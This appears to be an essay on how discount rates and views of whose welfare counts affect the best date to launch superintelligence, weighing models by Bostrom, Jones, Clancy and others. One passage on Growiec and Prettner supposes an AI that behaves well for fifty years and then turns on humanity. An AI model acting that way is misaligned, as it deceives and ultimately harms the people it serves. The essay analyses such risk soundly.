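Even if Thorstad is right, his result gives no reason to hurry. It lowers the value of preventing extinction relative to, for example, relieving poverty today. A timing decision compares a safer transition with an earlier one, and danger that persists after the transition makes the future it leads to less valuable. A risk of 20% a century is about 0.22% a year. On the assumptions in the first table, a society facing that risk should wait 22 years if a successful transition would end the risk, and 29 years if the risk would persist.

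Events other than extinction can also undo what a transition achieves. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* considers attempts to put the world into a lasting better state, such as preventing a catastrophe so that civilisation survives. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his work describes how "exogenous nullifying events" can later wipe out the difference such attempts make. A civilisation that escapes one disaster may fall to another, or a new civilisation might have replaced it anyway, so that the first disaster mattered less than people thought. The yearly chance of either works like a discount rate. In the common model, later disasters belong in m₁, and the chance of a replacement gives catastrophe a value above the zero that the model assigns to it.

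### Uncertainty about the rate

All these calculations treat the hazard as known. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1998 that if people are unsure which constant discount rate is correct, they should discount the far future at close to the lowest rate they think possible. He averaged the discount factors, not the rates.

*Extinction risk and longtermism* cites Ng's view that Stern's rate is at least ten times too high. Suppose someone thinks a constant hazard of 0.1% a year and one of 0.01% are equally likely. The overall chance that humanity survives to a given date is the average of the two chances:

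| Years from now | Survival at 0.1% | Survival at 0.01% | Average | Constant hazard with the same result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 99% | 95% | 0.054% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 90% | 64% | 0.045% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 61% | 31% | 0.024% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 37% | 18% | 0.017% |

Over 10,000 years, the chance of survival is 18% rather than one in 22,000, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the hazard is low. Survival is also evidence that the hazard is low. If civilisation lasted another 5,000 years, people then could be about 99% confident that the lower figure had been right.

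Weitzman's result caused a long dispute about interest rates. Christian Gollier pointed out in 2004 that a planner who compares the future values of projects, instead of their present values, gets the opposite answer, a rate that rises towards the highest one possible. Greaves reports that most of those involved now accept something like Weitzman's conclusion, though for different reasons. The puzzle does not arise for hazards, because averaging the chances of survival gives the overall chance.

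Some dangers may also not exist at all. Superintelligence might be impossible, for example, and *Extinction risk and longtermism* points out that whether it is possible is not a risk humanity faces anew each year. Compounding that risk every year would exaggerate the danger. The essay adds that many disasters would leave survivors. A nuclear war could kill most people without ending humanity, so the chance of such a war is a poor guide to how much to discount the welfare of everyone who lives after it.

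Uncertainty about the hazard affects the wait and the prize differently. Over a wait of 30 years, the person in the example should use a hazard of about 0.055%, the average of the two rates, because 30 years is too short for the lower rate to dominate. The prize depends on much longer periods, where the lowest rates matter most. *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. This is admittedly a personal judgement, but the best date hardly depends on the exact figure. Suppose a successful transition has a 5% chance of leading to a billion safe years, and otherwise leaves the hazard at 0.1%. The threshold then rises back to about 1%, and the wait falls back from 37 years to 30.

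Even a one-in-a-million chance of a billion safe years would remove more than half of those seven extra years, which may make this reasoning look less attractive. Tarsney examines the same difficulty in two models, one in which humanity spreads through space and one in which it stays on Earth. He finds that the case for longtermism is robust for people who maximise expected value and do not mind relying on minuscule probabilities of astronomical benefits, but that on some plausible views of the world it depends heavily on those probabilities. Someone who refuses to act on one chance in a million can reasonably ignore it here too and wait the full 37 years, but a 5% chance would be much harder to ignore.

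### Why fear of extinction can weaken the case for preventing it

Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that, under hazard-based discounting, the more likely people think human extinction is, the less reason they may have to invest in preventing it. In their model, each person faces a constant risk of death, humanity faces a separate constant risk of extinction, and people discount the future only because of these two risks.

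Suppose 1% of people die each year, births exactly replace them, and the yearly chance of extinction is 0.1%. The model then gives these approximate discount rates:

| Whose welfare counts | Discount rate | If the extinction hazard doubles |
|---|---|---|
| One person's own | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| A genetic lineage's (with the model's inheritance parameter at one half) | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| A family dynasty's, or society's in the long run | 0.1% | 0.2% |

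For a purely selfish person, dying alone and dying with everyone else are equally bad. People who care about their descendants as much as themselves can treat births as insurance against death, because someone will still be alive to benefit. Births don't insure against extinction, so extinction risk adds its full hazard to everyone's discount rate. Doubling that hazard barely changes the selfish person's rate but doubles society's. Extinction risk leads people to discount because they don't know when extinction will happen. If everyone knew the date, they would discount only for their own deaths before it.

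A higher discount rate makes long-term investments less attractive, and preventing extinction is usually one. Growiec and Prettner fear that a society that recognises the danger will become more short-sighted, neglect prevention and end up in greater danger. They think this helps explain why governments spend so little on preventing pandemics and other catastrophes. They allow an exception when people believe that a particular measure will work, because people can then approve it and lower their estimate of the hazard at the same time.

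The exception seems larger than they suggest, since a measure against extinction has little point unless people think it may work. Its value then depends heavily on how it reduces the risk. In Thorstad's simple model, a project that takes one percentage point off this century's risk is worth less in a more dangerous world, as the paradox predicts. A project that halves this century's risk is worth the same however dangerous the world is. One that ends the danger for good is worth more in a more dangerous world, because the alternative is worse.

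A successful transition might end the background hazard from other catastrophes for good. On this assumption, a greater hazard makes the transition more attractive, but the paradox still applies to the safety research that comes first. In the first table, under the same assumption, raising the background hazard from 0.1% to 1% cuts the time a society should spend on that research from 30 years to eight, which leaves it less prepared for the transition.

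Fear of the transition itself has the opposite effect. Doubling today's transition risk does not change the threshold but lengthens the wait by about seven years. Growiec and Prettner include AI among the dangers that could make people more impatient, and Ord's estimate of one in six also includes it. A society that controls the date should count the danger from AI in p, not in m. But a single government may not control the date. If a rival could make a reckless transition at any time, the government faces that danger even while it waits. This gives the government a reason to go sooner, which humanity as a whole does not have.

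## Positive pure time preference

If the prize is overwhelming, positive pure time preference changes the best date exactly as extra background hazard would, and the risk threshold in the common model is

p* = (m + δ) / (m + δ + r)

The table assumes a background hazard of 0.1% a year, a transition risk of 50% today and an r of 0.1.

| δ | Risk threshold | Best wait | Overall chance of a successful transition |
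|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 39 years | 95% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 32 years | 95% |
| 1% | 10% | 16 years | 89% |
| 3% | 24% | 7.5 years | 76% |

With a pure time preference of 3%, the society makes the transition about 32 years sooner than it would with none, and is about five times as likely to lose everything. The first percentage point shortens the wait by 23 years, while the next two together shorten it by less than nine.

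The assumption that the prize is overwhelming is also stronger when δ is positive. For a patient society, a long, safe future is enough to make the prize enormous. At 3%, an endless future is worth only about 33 undiscounted years of the same quality, so the prize is overwhelming only if each year after the transition is vastly better than a year now, or if far more people live to enjoy it. If life becomes perfectly safe but only twice as good, the best wait at 3% is 14 years instead of 7.5.

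### Nordhaus and the evidence of saving

The best-known defence of a higher rate comes from the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus. Nordhaus (2007), in *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, objected that Stern's call for immediate deep cuts in emissions depended on combining a near-zero δ with a particular utility function. *Debating Climate Economics* (2019) quotes his complaint that the conclusion "arises because of an extreme assumption about discounting". Nordhaus thought economists should choose δ and η together so that the Ramsey rule gives roughly the returns people actually earn on investments.

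One argument for a positive rate is that it helps avoid wasteful investment. A pound invested at 5% grows to about £132 in a century, while a pound in a project that returns 1.4% grows to about £4. A government that moves money from the first to the second in the name of future generations leaves them poorer. The other argument is that economists should treat people's saving choices as evidence rather than overrule them with their own ethics. People already decide how much to give up for the future whenever they save, and a planner with a δ near zero has to conclude that almost everyone is saving far too little, as Ramsey did about his example of a family with £500 a year.

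Only the sum δ + ηg can be estimated from returns, which is a problem for choosing the best date. Suppose capital returns 5% and consumption grows at 2%. Then δ is 3% if η is 1, 1% if η is 2, and 0.1% if η is 2.45. All three fit the market equally well, but in the table above they imply waits of 7.5, 16 and 32 years. Someone choosing a climate policy can apply the whole 5% to future consumption and hardly needs to separate δ from ηg, but a model that measures welfare directly needs δ alone.

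It is also unclear whose patience the market rate reflects. *Discounting Nordhaus* appeals to the Cambridge Theorem, a result about economies in which both workers and owners of capital save. In steady growth, the return on capital equals the growth rate divided by the share of their income that the owners save. If the economy grows at 2% and owners save 40% of their income, the return is 5% however patient the workers are. A planner who copies the market rate would then adopt the owners' preferences. The theorem depends on a theory of growth that most economists do not use, but a milder version of the worry applies without it, because rich people own most of the capital and later generations own none.

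Economists who thought Stern's rate too low did not fully agree on what should replace it. Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, was sceptical of Stern's rate but thought economists were much less sure which interest rate to use instead. Safe government bonds, for example, usually pay far less than shares.

*Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review* (2007) accepts that comparisons with market returns are important but argues that their moral significance is limited. This seems right. Returns measure what a society gives up when it funds one project instead of another, which every planner should know, but they don't measure how much a death in 2100 matters. The argument from waste also has little force against delay for the sake of survival, since the £132 is worthless if nobody is alive to spend it.

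### What a government owes to impatient citizens

A second defence appeals to democracy. In 1963 the economist Stephen Marglin took it as an axiom that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of its present citizens. On this view, if citizens care less about the distant future, officials who plan as if citizens cared equally about it are imposing a morality that nobody voted for. Parfit replied that this doesn't show the citizens to be right. An official could accept his reply and still feel bound by the voters' preferences, but this defence doesn't help a voter decide which date to support.

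It is also unclear which preferences should count. Someone who would rather have a holiday this year than next is impatient about her own life, but she may still think that her grandchildren's lives matter as much as hers. A government can respect both preferences by discounting within each life and then giving all lives equal weight, whether they begin in 1990 or 2190. Most saving decisions concern the saver's own retirement or family, so they are much better evidence of the first preference than of the second. Anyone using the democratic argument for a high δ needs evidence about what people want for later generations, which surveys might provide.

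Citizens also disagree, and there is more than one democratic way to combine their views. Suppose 40% of them have a δ of zero, 20% have 1% and 40% have 3%, and they all accept the assumptions of the first table. In a majority vote between dates, the median voter's choice wins, so the society waits 16 years. If the government instead averages the weight that citizens put on each future year, the patient ones gradually take over:

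| Years from now | Average weight on welfare | Constant rate with the same result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49% | 0.7% |
| 500 | 40% | 0.2% |

The impatient citizens give almost no weight to what happens 500 years from now, so nearly all the remaining weight comes from the patient ones. If a successful transition leads to a long enough future, the best date under this method is close to the patient citizens' best date of 39 years. The falling discount rate also brings back Ramsey's problem that a later government may want to change the plan.

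Children and people not yet born have no vote on when the transition happens. Defenders can fairly answer that the same is true of wars, constitutions and public debt, and that no democracy could function if it had to represent everybody who might ever live. But although later voters can usually repeal earlier decisions, they can't undo a failed transition. An impatient majority's choice also affects how likely it is that there will be any later voters.

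### Giving less weight to distant forecasts

Some opponents of a pause in AI development defend a small discount on practical grounds. They agree that later welfare matters just as much in principle, but argue that forecasts become less reliable the further ahead they reach. A cure for cancer that arrives in five years instead of fifteen would certainly save many people from suffering and death, and they think it would be strange to give that up for a tiny, speculative improvement in humanity's chances thousands of years from now. On this view, a five-year delay would not be worth a 0.001 percentage point reduction in existential risk, but a ten-point reduction would make the case for a pause much stronger.

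Both judgements are reasonable, but they barely narrow down the discount rate. Suppose the transition risk starts at 20%, the good future would otherwise be endless, and life during the wait adds little value. A society should then refuse the first trade at any discount rate above about 0.00025% a year and accept the second at any rate below about 2.4%. Almost every proposed rate falls between the two. The example counts against refusing to discount at all while expecting an immensely long future, but it gives no reason to prefer a rate of 1% to one of 0.1%.

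The argument also conflates several kinds of doubt. Someone who doubts that a pause would make AI much safer should change r, the rate at which transition risk falls, not δ. Someone who doubts that a benefit will occur should account for this in the benefit's probability, which, as Parfit pointed out, need not fall by the same proportion every year.

Confidence in the good effects of a successful transition might stop falling if the transition locks in a particular future. Suppose this confidence normally falls by 1% a year. After a thousand years it is below 0.01%. But if there is also a 10% chance that the transition leads to a stable state, in which institutions or AI systems preserve what it achieved, confidence levels off at about 10%. A forecast for the year 12,000 is then about as good as one for the year 3000. A constant discount rate does not account for this possibility.

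Defenders can rightly reply that a prediction of lock-in is itself speculative, since nobody has seen a civilisation stay the same for ten thousand years. That is a reason to lower the 10%, perhaps by a lot, but even a weight of 1% would be enormous compared with the weight left after a thousand years of discounting at a constant 1% rate. The dispute then becomes the one about small probabilities that Tarsney examined. Extinction is an easier case because it is permanent.

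If forecasts do get steadily worse with distance, that is a reason for the society to wait longer. In the common model, δ lowers the value of life after the transition and also counts against delay. Ignorance about the remote future only lowers that value. People in 2050 will probably be about as good at predicting 2060 as people today are at predicting 2036, so postponing the transition doesn't make its effects harder to foresee when the time comes. This kind of doubt therefore works like m₁, the hazard after the transition. Suppose life after the transition is twenty times as good, but confidence in its lasting falls by 1% a year from the day of the transition. With no pure time preference, the best wait rises from 39 years to 46. If δ were 1% instead, the wait would be about 17 years.

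### A year without science

The four economic models below examine the same trade-off with more detail about growth, health and population. None of them solves for the best date of a one-off transition, though the first comes close.

Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, asks whether humanity would gain by pausing science for a year. He assumes that advances in biology will let small groups engineer unusually deadly viruses from about 2038, and that a pause would postpone this danger by a year. The pause would also postpone the benefits of science. In his model, a year of science eventually raises everyone's income by 0.25% and improves health.

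Clancy quantifies the forecasting argument. He uses a discount rate of 2% a year for the chance that the world changes so much that past trends become useless for predicting a policy's effects, and he does not discount for time itself. Transformative AI accounts for 1.6 points of the rate, a break in economic trends for 0.3 and extinction for 0.08.

Heavier discounting strengthens the case for the pause, because the harm from science arrives before most of the benefits. Clancy estimates that discoveries take 20 years to become useful technology and another 54 to reach the average person. At 2% a year, benefits 74 years away keep only 22% of their weight, while a danger 15 years away keeps 74%.

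Deaths alone are still not enough to justify one. The new dangers would have to kill an extra 0.13% to 0.15% of people a year, and Clancy's estimates are far lower. He bases them on a tournament in which biosecurity experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions) debated the risks before forecasting them. The experts' forecasts imply about 0.04% and the superforecasters' about 0.002%.

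Extinction changes the picture, because it also destroys whatever would have come after the period that anyone can predict. Clancy calculates how valuable that later future must be for a pause to be worthwhile:

| Whose forecasts | Yearly chance of extinction from the new dangers | Break-even value of the later future, in years of present world welfare | Break-even discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
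| Biosecurity experts | 0.023% | 95 to 472 | 0.2% to 1.1% |
| Superforecasters | 0.00016% | 19,000 to 91,000 | 0.001% to 0.005% |

The ranges come from two models of health and population. The last column gives the yearly discount rate at which a future that stays as good as the present forever would be worth that much. Someone who trusts the experts should favour the pause if they discount that future by less than about 0.5% a year, roughly the middle of the range, and oppose it if they discount by much more. At Stern's rate of 0.1%, the pause is worthwhile if the experts' forecasts are right, but not if the superforecasters' are.

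Clancy puts the chance that the superforecasters are right at about three in four, partly because forecasters who were better at predicting other people's answers tended to expect less danger. He concludes that governments should speed up science and pay separately to reduce its risks. His calculation is closely related to whether to wait a little longer, but it covers only a single year and doesn't show how long a worthwhile pause should last. He also assumes that AI will keep advancing while the rest of science stops, so the calculation is a poor guide to a pause in AI itself.

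### How much risk growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones starts with a model in which AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but adds a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. He treats all the growth and danger as arriving at once, so a higher discount rate shrinks the gain and the loss by the same proportion and does not affect the answer.

The answer depends instead on η, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value in the Ramsey rule. If η is 1, society should use the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for a 55-fold rise in consumption. If η is 2, it should stop after 4.5 years, at a risk of 4%. These years measure how much AI to use, not when to start. If the extinction risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, society should not use the AI at all for either value of η.

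The difference arises because welfare has a ceiling when η is above 1. Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. With η at 2, this puts the ceiling only one sixth above the welfare of an average American today. Even infinite wealth cannot raise welfare above that ceiling, so it is worth only a small risk of losing everything.

In his second model, society decides once and for all whether to adopt AI, with a single risk of extinction at the start. Here discounting does matter. Jones adds up the welfare of everyone alive at each date, so births offset part of the discount rate and deaths add to it. If time preference minus the birth rate is 1%, the death rate is 1% a year and η is 2, the highest risk worth taking for immediate infinite consumption is 7.1%. If time preference minus the birth rate is instead −0.45%, the highest acceptable risk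 falls to 3.1%, because the future that extinction would destroy gets more weight. The overall discount rate is still positive in this case, once deaths are added.

If AI also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years on average instead of 100, the same change has the opposite effect and raises the highest acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. Longer lives add directly to total welfare and aren't limited by the ceiling on consumption. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths also make the population grow faster forever. He points out that the result doesn't depend on this faster growth, since doubling lifespans with a constant number of births would still justify a risk of up to 50% if nobody discounted.

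These are now-or-never choices. Jones acknowledges that it may be better to delay until the risk can fall no further, but leaves that out. Adding it is straightforward. Let D be the full yearly discount rate before the transition, including deaths and subtracting births. If AI brings infinite consumption but no reduction in deaths, the threshold is

p* = [D / (D + r)] × (the share of the highest possible welfare that people still lack)

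With η at 2, people now lack one seventh of the highest possible welfare, and ordinary growth of 2% a year shrinks that share by 2% a year. At Jones's usual rate, D is 2%, so with r at 0.1 the threshold starts at 2.4% and slowly falls. A transition risk that starts at 50% meets it after 38 years, when both are about 1.1%. A similar calculation covers the case in which AI halves the death rate:

| Time preference minus births | Highest risk, now or never | Best wait | Highest risk, now or never, if AI halves deaths | Best wait if AI halves deaths |
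|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 10% | 29 years | 19% | 21 years |
| 1% | 7% | 38 years | 30% | 22 years |
| −0.45% | 3% | 53 years | 91% | 23 years |

So Jones's most striking result has very little bearing on timing. In the bottom row, a society that halves its death rate makes its discounted future about eleven times larger, so it would accept a 91% risk if the only alternative were never halving it. But by waiting a year it loses only about half a percent of that future, while safety research removes a tenth of the risk. It should wait roughly as long as a much less patient society that would refuse any risk above 19%. Without the longer lives, time preference brings the date forward, as it usually does.

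Growiec and Prettner (2026) also concentrate on how much risk to accept. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, they compare a future in which AI takes over the economy and serves human interests with several in which it does not. In the good case, growth can approach the pace at which computing hardware accumulates, historically 20% to 30% a year. They find that a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction, and might refuse to develop the AI if that risk could not fall to zero. Only an unbounded utility function overturns this, and even then the planner would spend heavily on safety.

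A planner who insisted on zero risk would never act in the common model, because transition risk keeps falling but never disappears. Growiec and Prettner don't ask how long to wait, but they also consider extinction that comes some time after the takeover, and δ determines how much that later loss counts. At a δ of 3% a year, extinction fifty years after the transition destroys only about 22% of the discounted value of an otherwise endless and constant future. An impatient society should therefore be more willing to accept an AI that is likely to behave well for fifty years and then turn on it. Many people would consider this a strong objection to the rate.

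### Growth that pays for safety

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, technology improves at a fixed pace. At each moment the planner decides how much consumption to give up to make it safer, rather than choosing a date or a single level of risk. The planner can have any discount rate. Early on, people are poor enough that extra consumption matters a lot, and the discounted future is not very valuable, so the planner accepts dangerous technologies. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less compared with staying alive. If the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough, the danger first rises and then falls towards zero, and humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely.

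This may reassure people who worry that impatient governments will destroy the world. Even at a δ of 3%, losing the future means losing the equivalent of about 33 years of life for everyone. That loss doesn't shrink as people get richer, while the benefit of another 1% of consumption does. A higher δ delays the point at which safety becomes worth the lost consumption, and people face extra danger in the meantime, but growth can still bring that point about.

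Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that faster technological progress usually reduces the total danger, because humanity spends less time at each dangerous stage. If it takes 50 years to reach safety at a hazard of 0.2% a year, the chance of getting there is 90%. Doubling the speed of progress raises the chance to 95%, provided that the annual hazard at each stage doesn't rise.

The result holds only if everything that affects safety speeds up together. In one of their examples, dangerous technology accelerates while the policies that control it improve at their old pace, and humanity's chance of long-term survival drops to zero. Postponing only the transition, while safety research continues, instead lets safety improve relative to the dangerous technology.

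They also treat the risk of taking a new step separately from the risk of living at a given level of technology. If each step carries a fixed risk, taking it sooner doesn't change the chance of surviving it. In the common model that risk falls with time, so taking the step sooner makes survival less likely unless the safety research speeds up as well.

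## Counting only the people alive today

A society that counts only the people now alive can be in a hurry without any pure time preference, because a person's yearly chance of dying is probably much higher than humanity's yearly chance of extinction. On this existing-people view, someone who dies during the wait never gets the prize, even if humanity later does. The background hazard m is therefore the yearly chance that a person dies. Bostrom, whose 2026 paper is the fullest account of what this view implies, sets m at 2.5%, 25 times Stern's figure for extinction.

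The view has roots in population ethics. *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* starts from a slogan of the philosopher Jan Narveson, who wrote in 1973 that we are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy ...". One reason for neutrality is that if nobody creates a person who would have had a good life, that person is not around to be worse off. But neutrality can seem odd, because a future life could contain all the joy, knowledge and love that make present lives valuable. The existing-people view is stricter than the slogan. Someone who accepts the slogan could still care about a child who is certain to be born next year, but the existing-people view does not count that child.

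Bostrom thinks that counting only the people alive today might be one part of a more complicated view, like a caucus in a "moral parliament", and that it is worth working out what each part implies. Replying to critics of the new paper, he wrote that he would not argue that its stance is correct. In 2003 he had reasoned from something close to the opposite view.

### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom first asks whether people alive today would live longer, on average, if someone launched superintelligence now or if nobody ever did. He assumes they would live another 40 years without it, which is global life expectancy at birth (about 73) minus the median age (a little over 30), rounded down. With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate they would live another 1,400 years on average.

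Launching now therefore raises life expectancy if

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk p below 97%. At a risk of 96%, for example, people could expect 56 more years on average instead of 40, though nearly all of that average comes from the 4% chance of a very long life.

Most people don't value their years in this way. Few would flip a coin to double their remaining lifespan if tails meant immediate death. Bostrom uses an estimate from health economics that the value of a lifespan rises with its length to the power of 0.74, so a life 35 times as long is worth about 14 times as much. That lowers the break-even risk only from 97% to 93%. In a reply to a critic, Bostrom warned that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" would be misleading, because the calculation shows only where life expectancy breaks even. The calculation also leaves out the option of waiting.

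### The best date without discounting

With no time preference and no change in the quality of life, the common model's threshold becomes

p* = (m − m₁) / (m + r)

where m is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1,400. Suppose the transition risk is 50% today. The AI safety researcher Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, gives about that probability that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI, although his figure covers the whole course of its development and not a launch today. If the risk falls by exactly 10% a year, r is 0.105 and the threshold is 0.0243/0.130, or about 19%. The risk reaches that level after 9.4 years.

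By then, on Bostrom's assumptions, about 21% of the people now alive will have died, and the rest will face the 19% transition risk. Someone alive today therefore has a 64% chance of reaching the long life after the transition, compared with 50% if the launch is immediate. Waiting 30 years would cut the transition risk to 2%, but more than half of today's people would die first, and the chance would fall to 46%. A society that cared only about humanity's survival and faced a background hazard of 0.1% a year would wait about 39 years from the same starting risk.

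Critics have called the figure of 1,400 years arbitrary, and have doubted that everyone would get the treatment. Both doubts matter a great deal to the choice between now and never, but less to the date:

| Remaining life after a success | Highest risk, now or never | Risk threshold if waiting is possible | Best wait from a risk of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33% | 6% | 19.5 years |
| 1,400 years for a tenth of people, 40 for the rest | 77% | 15% | 11.5 years |
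| 1,400 years for everyone | 97% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| Unlimited | 100% | 19% | 9.1 years |

Only the first row, in which superintelligence adds 20 years of life but doesn't cure ageing, changes the date much. Once the gain reaches a few hundred years, increasing it further hardly affects the threshold.

The speed of safety progress matters more:

| Yearly fall in transition risk | Risk threshold | Best wait from 20% | Best wait from 50% | Best wait from 80% |
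|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| 5% | 32% | None | 8.8 years | 18 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow and very fast progress again favour an early launch. At 1% a year, a person facing a 50% transition risk gains half a percentage point of safety from the first year of waiting, but has a 2.5% chance of not surviving that year. If safety research stopped altogether, the threshold would return to the now-or-never figure of 97%. From a starting risk of 50%, no steady rate of progress justifies waiting more than about 9.6 years, and from 80% the limit is about 20 years. (Readers who check Bostrom's own table will find 14.3 years for a risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year. His formula gives 31.4.)

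Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers have the finished system to study, then slow down as they run out of easy problems. Suppose the system exists today with a transition risk of 50%, and the risk halves each year for two years and then falls by 10% a year. During the fast period, waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk is above a threshold of 3.4%. After two years the risk is 12.5%, which is still above that threshold, but the slowdown raises the threshold to 19%, so the wait should end. This is why he advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the capability quickly, then pausing for some months or a few years before deploying it fully. A pause before the system exists reduces the risk less for each year of life lost.

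### Whose death rate?

The 2.5% annual death rate is the weakest number in the calculation. If it stays constant, people live an average of 40 more years, but it overstates how many will die early. Bostrom himself says that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or a little under 0.8% of the world's population. Most people now alive will die several decades from now, when they are old.

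This matters because the best date depends on how fast people are dying at the time of the transition. If a successful transition would rejuvenate everyone who is still alive, a year's delay costs the existing population only those who die in that year. The same formula then gives the following results, with a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year:

| Yearly chance of death around the time of the transition | Risk threshold | Best wait |
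|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4% | 24 years |
| 1% | 8% | 17 years |
| 2.5% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 5% | 32% | 4.3 years |
| 10% | 48% | 4 months |

The death rate among people alive today will rise as they age. If it is around 1% at the time of the decision, they should wait about 17 years, nearly twice as long as in Bostrom's version. That is still less than half the 39 years that a society concerned only with humanity's survival would wait. Counting only existing people shortens the wait at any realistic death rate, but by less than Bostrom's figures suggest.

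The table also shows that people's interests conflict. Someone very old or seriously ill, with a 10% chance of dying each year, should want the launch almost at once, despite a risk of nearly one in two. A healthy 20-year-old should wait until she begins to age, because she already has the death rate that Bostrom expects superintelligence to provide. A transition this year would expose her to the whole risk without making her any safer in the meantime.

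Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off makes the best date earlier, since old, sick and poor people have the least to lose and the most to gain. The main exception is what he calls the "full cup" view, on which about seventy years of life is enough for anyone. A successful transition is then worth less, and the young have the most to lose from an early failure, so the best date is later. He rejects this view because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which a successful transition might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients over 80, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

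This changes if ordinary medicine slows ageing first. In one of Bostrom's examples, people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years, even without superintelligence. They could then wait 50 years for a much safer launch and lose fewer lives than they would by waiting ten years at today's death rates. Some critics think he should have estimated how likely such a breakthrough is, instead of treating it as a variation on the main case. The criticism is fair, because anyone who thinks there is a good chance of a breakthrough within a few decades has a selfish reason to wait.

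### Whether each generation would postpone it

Counting only the people now alive might seem to postpone the transition forever. Because the population renews itself, the average person a year from now will again have about 40 years left. If people calculate today that they should wait nine years, they may reach the same answer next year and every year after that.

People who wait for the best date won't keep postponing it, because the transition risk falls as they wait. The threshold depends only on death rates before and after the transition and on the speed of safety progress, so it stays the same as long as those don't change. After a year, the risk has dropped from 50% to 45%, the threshold is still 19%, and the formula gives a wait of 8.4 years, which leaves the date unchanged.

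Realistic death rates change the best date slightly. Suppose that when the decision comes, the yearly death rate is 1% among survivors of today's population but only 0.8% among everyone then alive, because children born in the meantime rarely die. A society that repeated the calculation for the whole population would accept a risk of about 6% instead of 8%, and would wait about two years longer.

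Launch could be delayed forever if control of the date keeps passing to new people with their own reasons to wait. In Bostrom's example, the decision-makers always come from a group that is neither very old nor very sick. They plan to launch in a few decades, but by then a new cohort has replaced them and chooses to wait as well. A council of healthy 20-year-olds that changed its members every year would never launch, unless it expected life to get better as well as longer. The council would have to be very young, because one whose members always had a 0.5% chance of dying each year would launch after 24 years. Bostrom also mentions procrastination, like that of a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. That is a failure to follow the calculation, and it could happen on any view of whose welfare counts.

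### What people want besides a longer life

Most of the criticism concerns what the calculation leaves out. In a reply to Bostrom, the researcher Jan Kulveit pointed out that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and may even want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agrees, but he thinks love within families roughly cancels out, because grandparents would wait for their grandchildren's sake while young people would hurry for their grandparents' sake. This may be right about living relatives, but it doesn't address the wish that humanity should survive, which he leaves to an analysis of existential risk that he says he may never write.

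Even a modest concern for future generations changes the best date a lot. One reader re-ran Bostrom's formula assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for all future generations. In the 50% example, with his death rate of 2.5%, the wait rises from 9.4 years to almost 20, and the transition risk falls from 19% to 6%. People could still expect to live about 820 more years. They can gain this much safety for a small loss of life expectancy because life expectancy changes slowly around its peak. Launching three years after the date that maximizes it lowers it by only about 1%.

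The mathematician Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, thinks people's real preferences are much further from the model. He expects that if asked what risk of dying in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, most people would think the question mad and would not accept even 1%. This is only a guess, and someone with a terminal illness might answer differently. But anyone who wants to act on the model should have to show that people would accept its trade-offs, and Bostrom has no evidence that they would.

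Häggström also accuses Bostrom of preparing a motte-and-bailey, which means advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. He expects readers to conclude that high risks are worth running, while Bostrom can answer that he was only working out what one view implies. The charge is partly fair. The title and introduction do limit the paper to existing people, and Bostrom warns at the end that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. But in the conclusion he also calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence, which is true only if the deaths of individuals are what matters. When Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper misleadingly, Bostrom replied that this was plausible.

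The surgery analogy has another weakness, which is that a patient can refuse an operation. Häggström thinks that nobody should launch superintelligence without the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and he finds it shocking that Bostrom does not discuss consent. Bostrom answered a similar objection by saying that patients make the final decision but may still want to know the odds, and that one can study the odds without deciding who should choose. That seems right, but requiring consent could also change the launch date. Half of the world's people are younger than about 30, while the old account for a large share of deaths. Even a purely selfish majority might therefore vote for a later launch than the date that would give people the most total years of life.

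### Earlier generations and the lives of others

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thinks that if earlier generations had followed the same analysis, they would have gambled everything on tenuous chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Suppose that rulers in 1300 had a device with a 10% chance of giving everyone then alive another 1,400 years and a 90% chance of killing them all, and that nobody could hope to improve it within a lifetime. Using it would have raised life expectancy to 140 years, so on the existing-people view they should have used it, even though doing so would probably have ended humanity.

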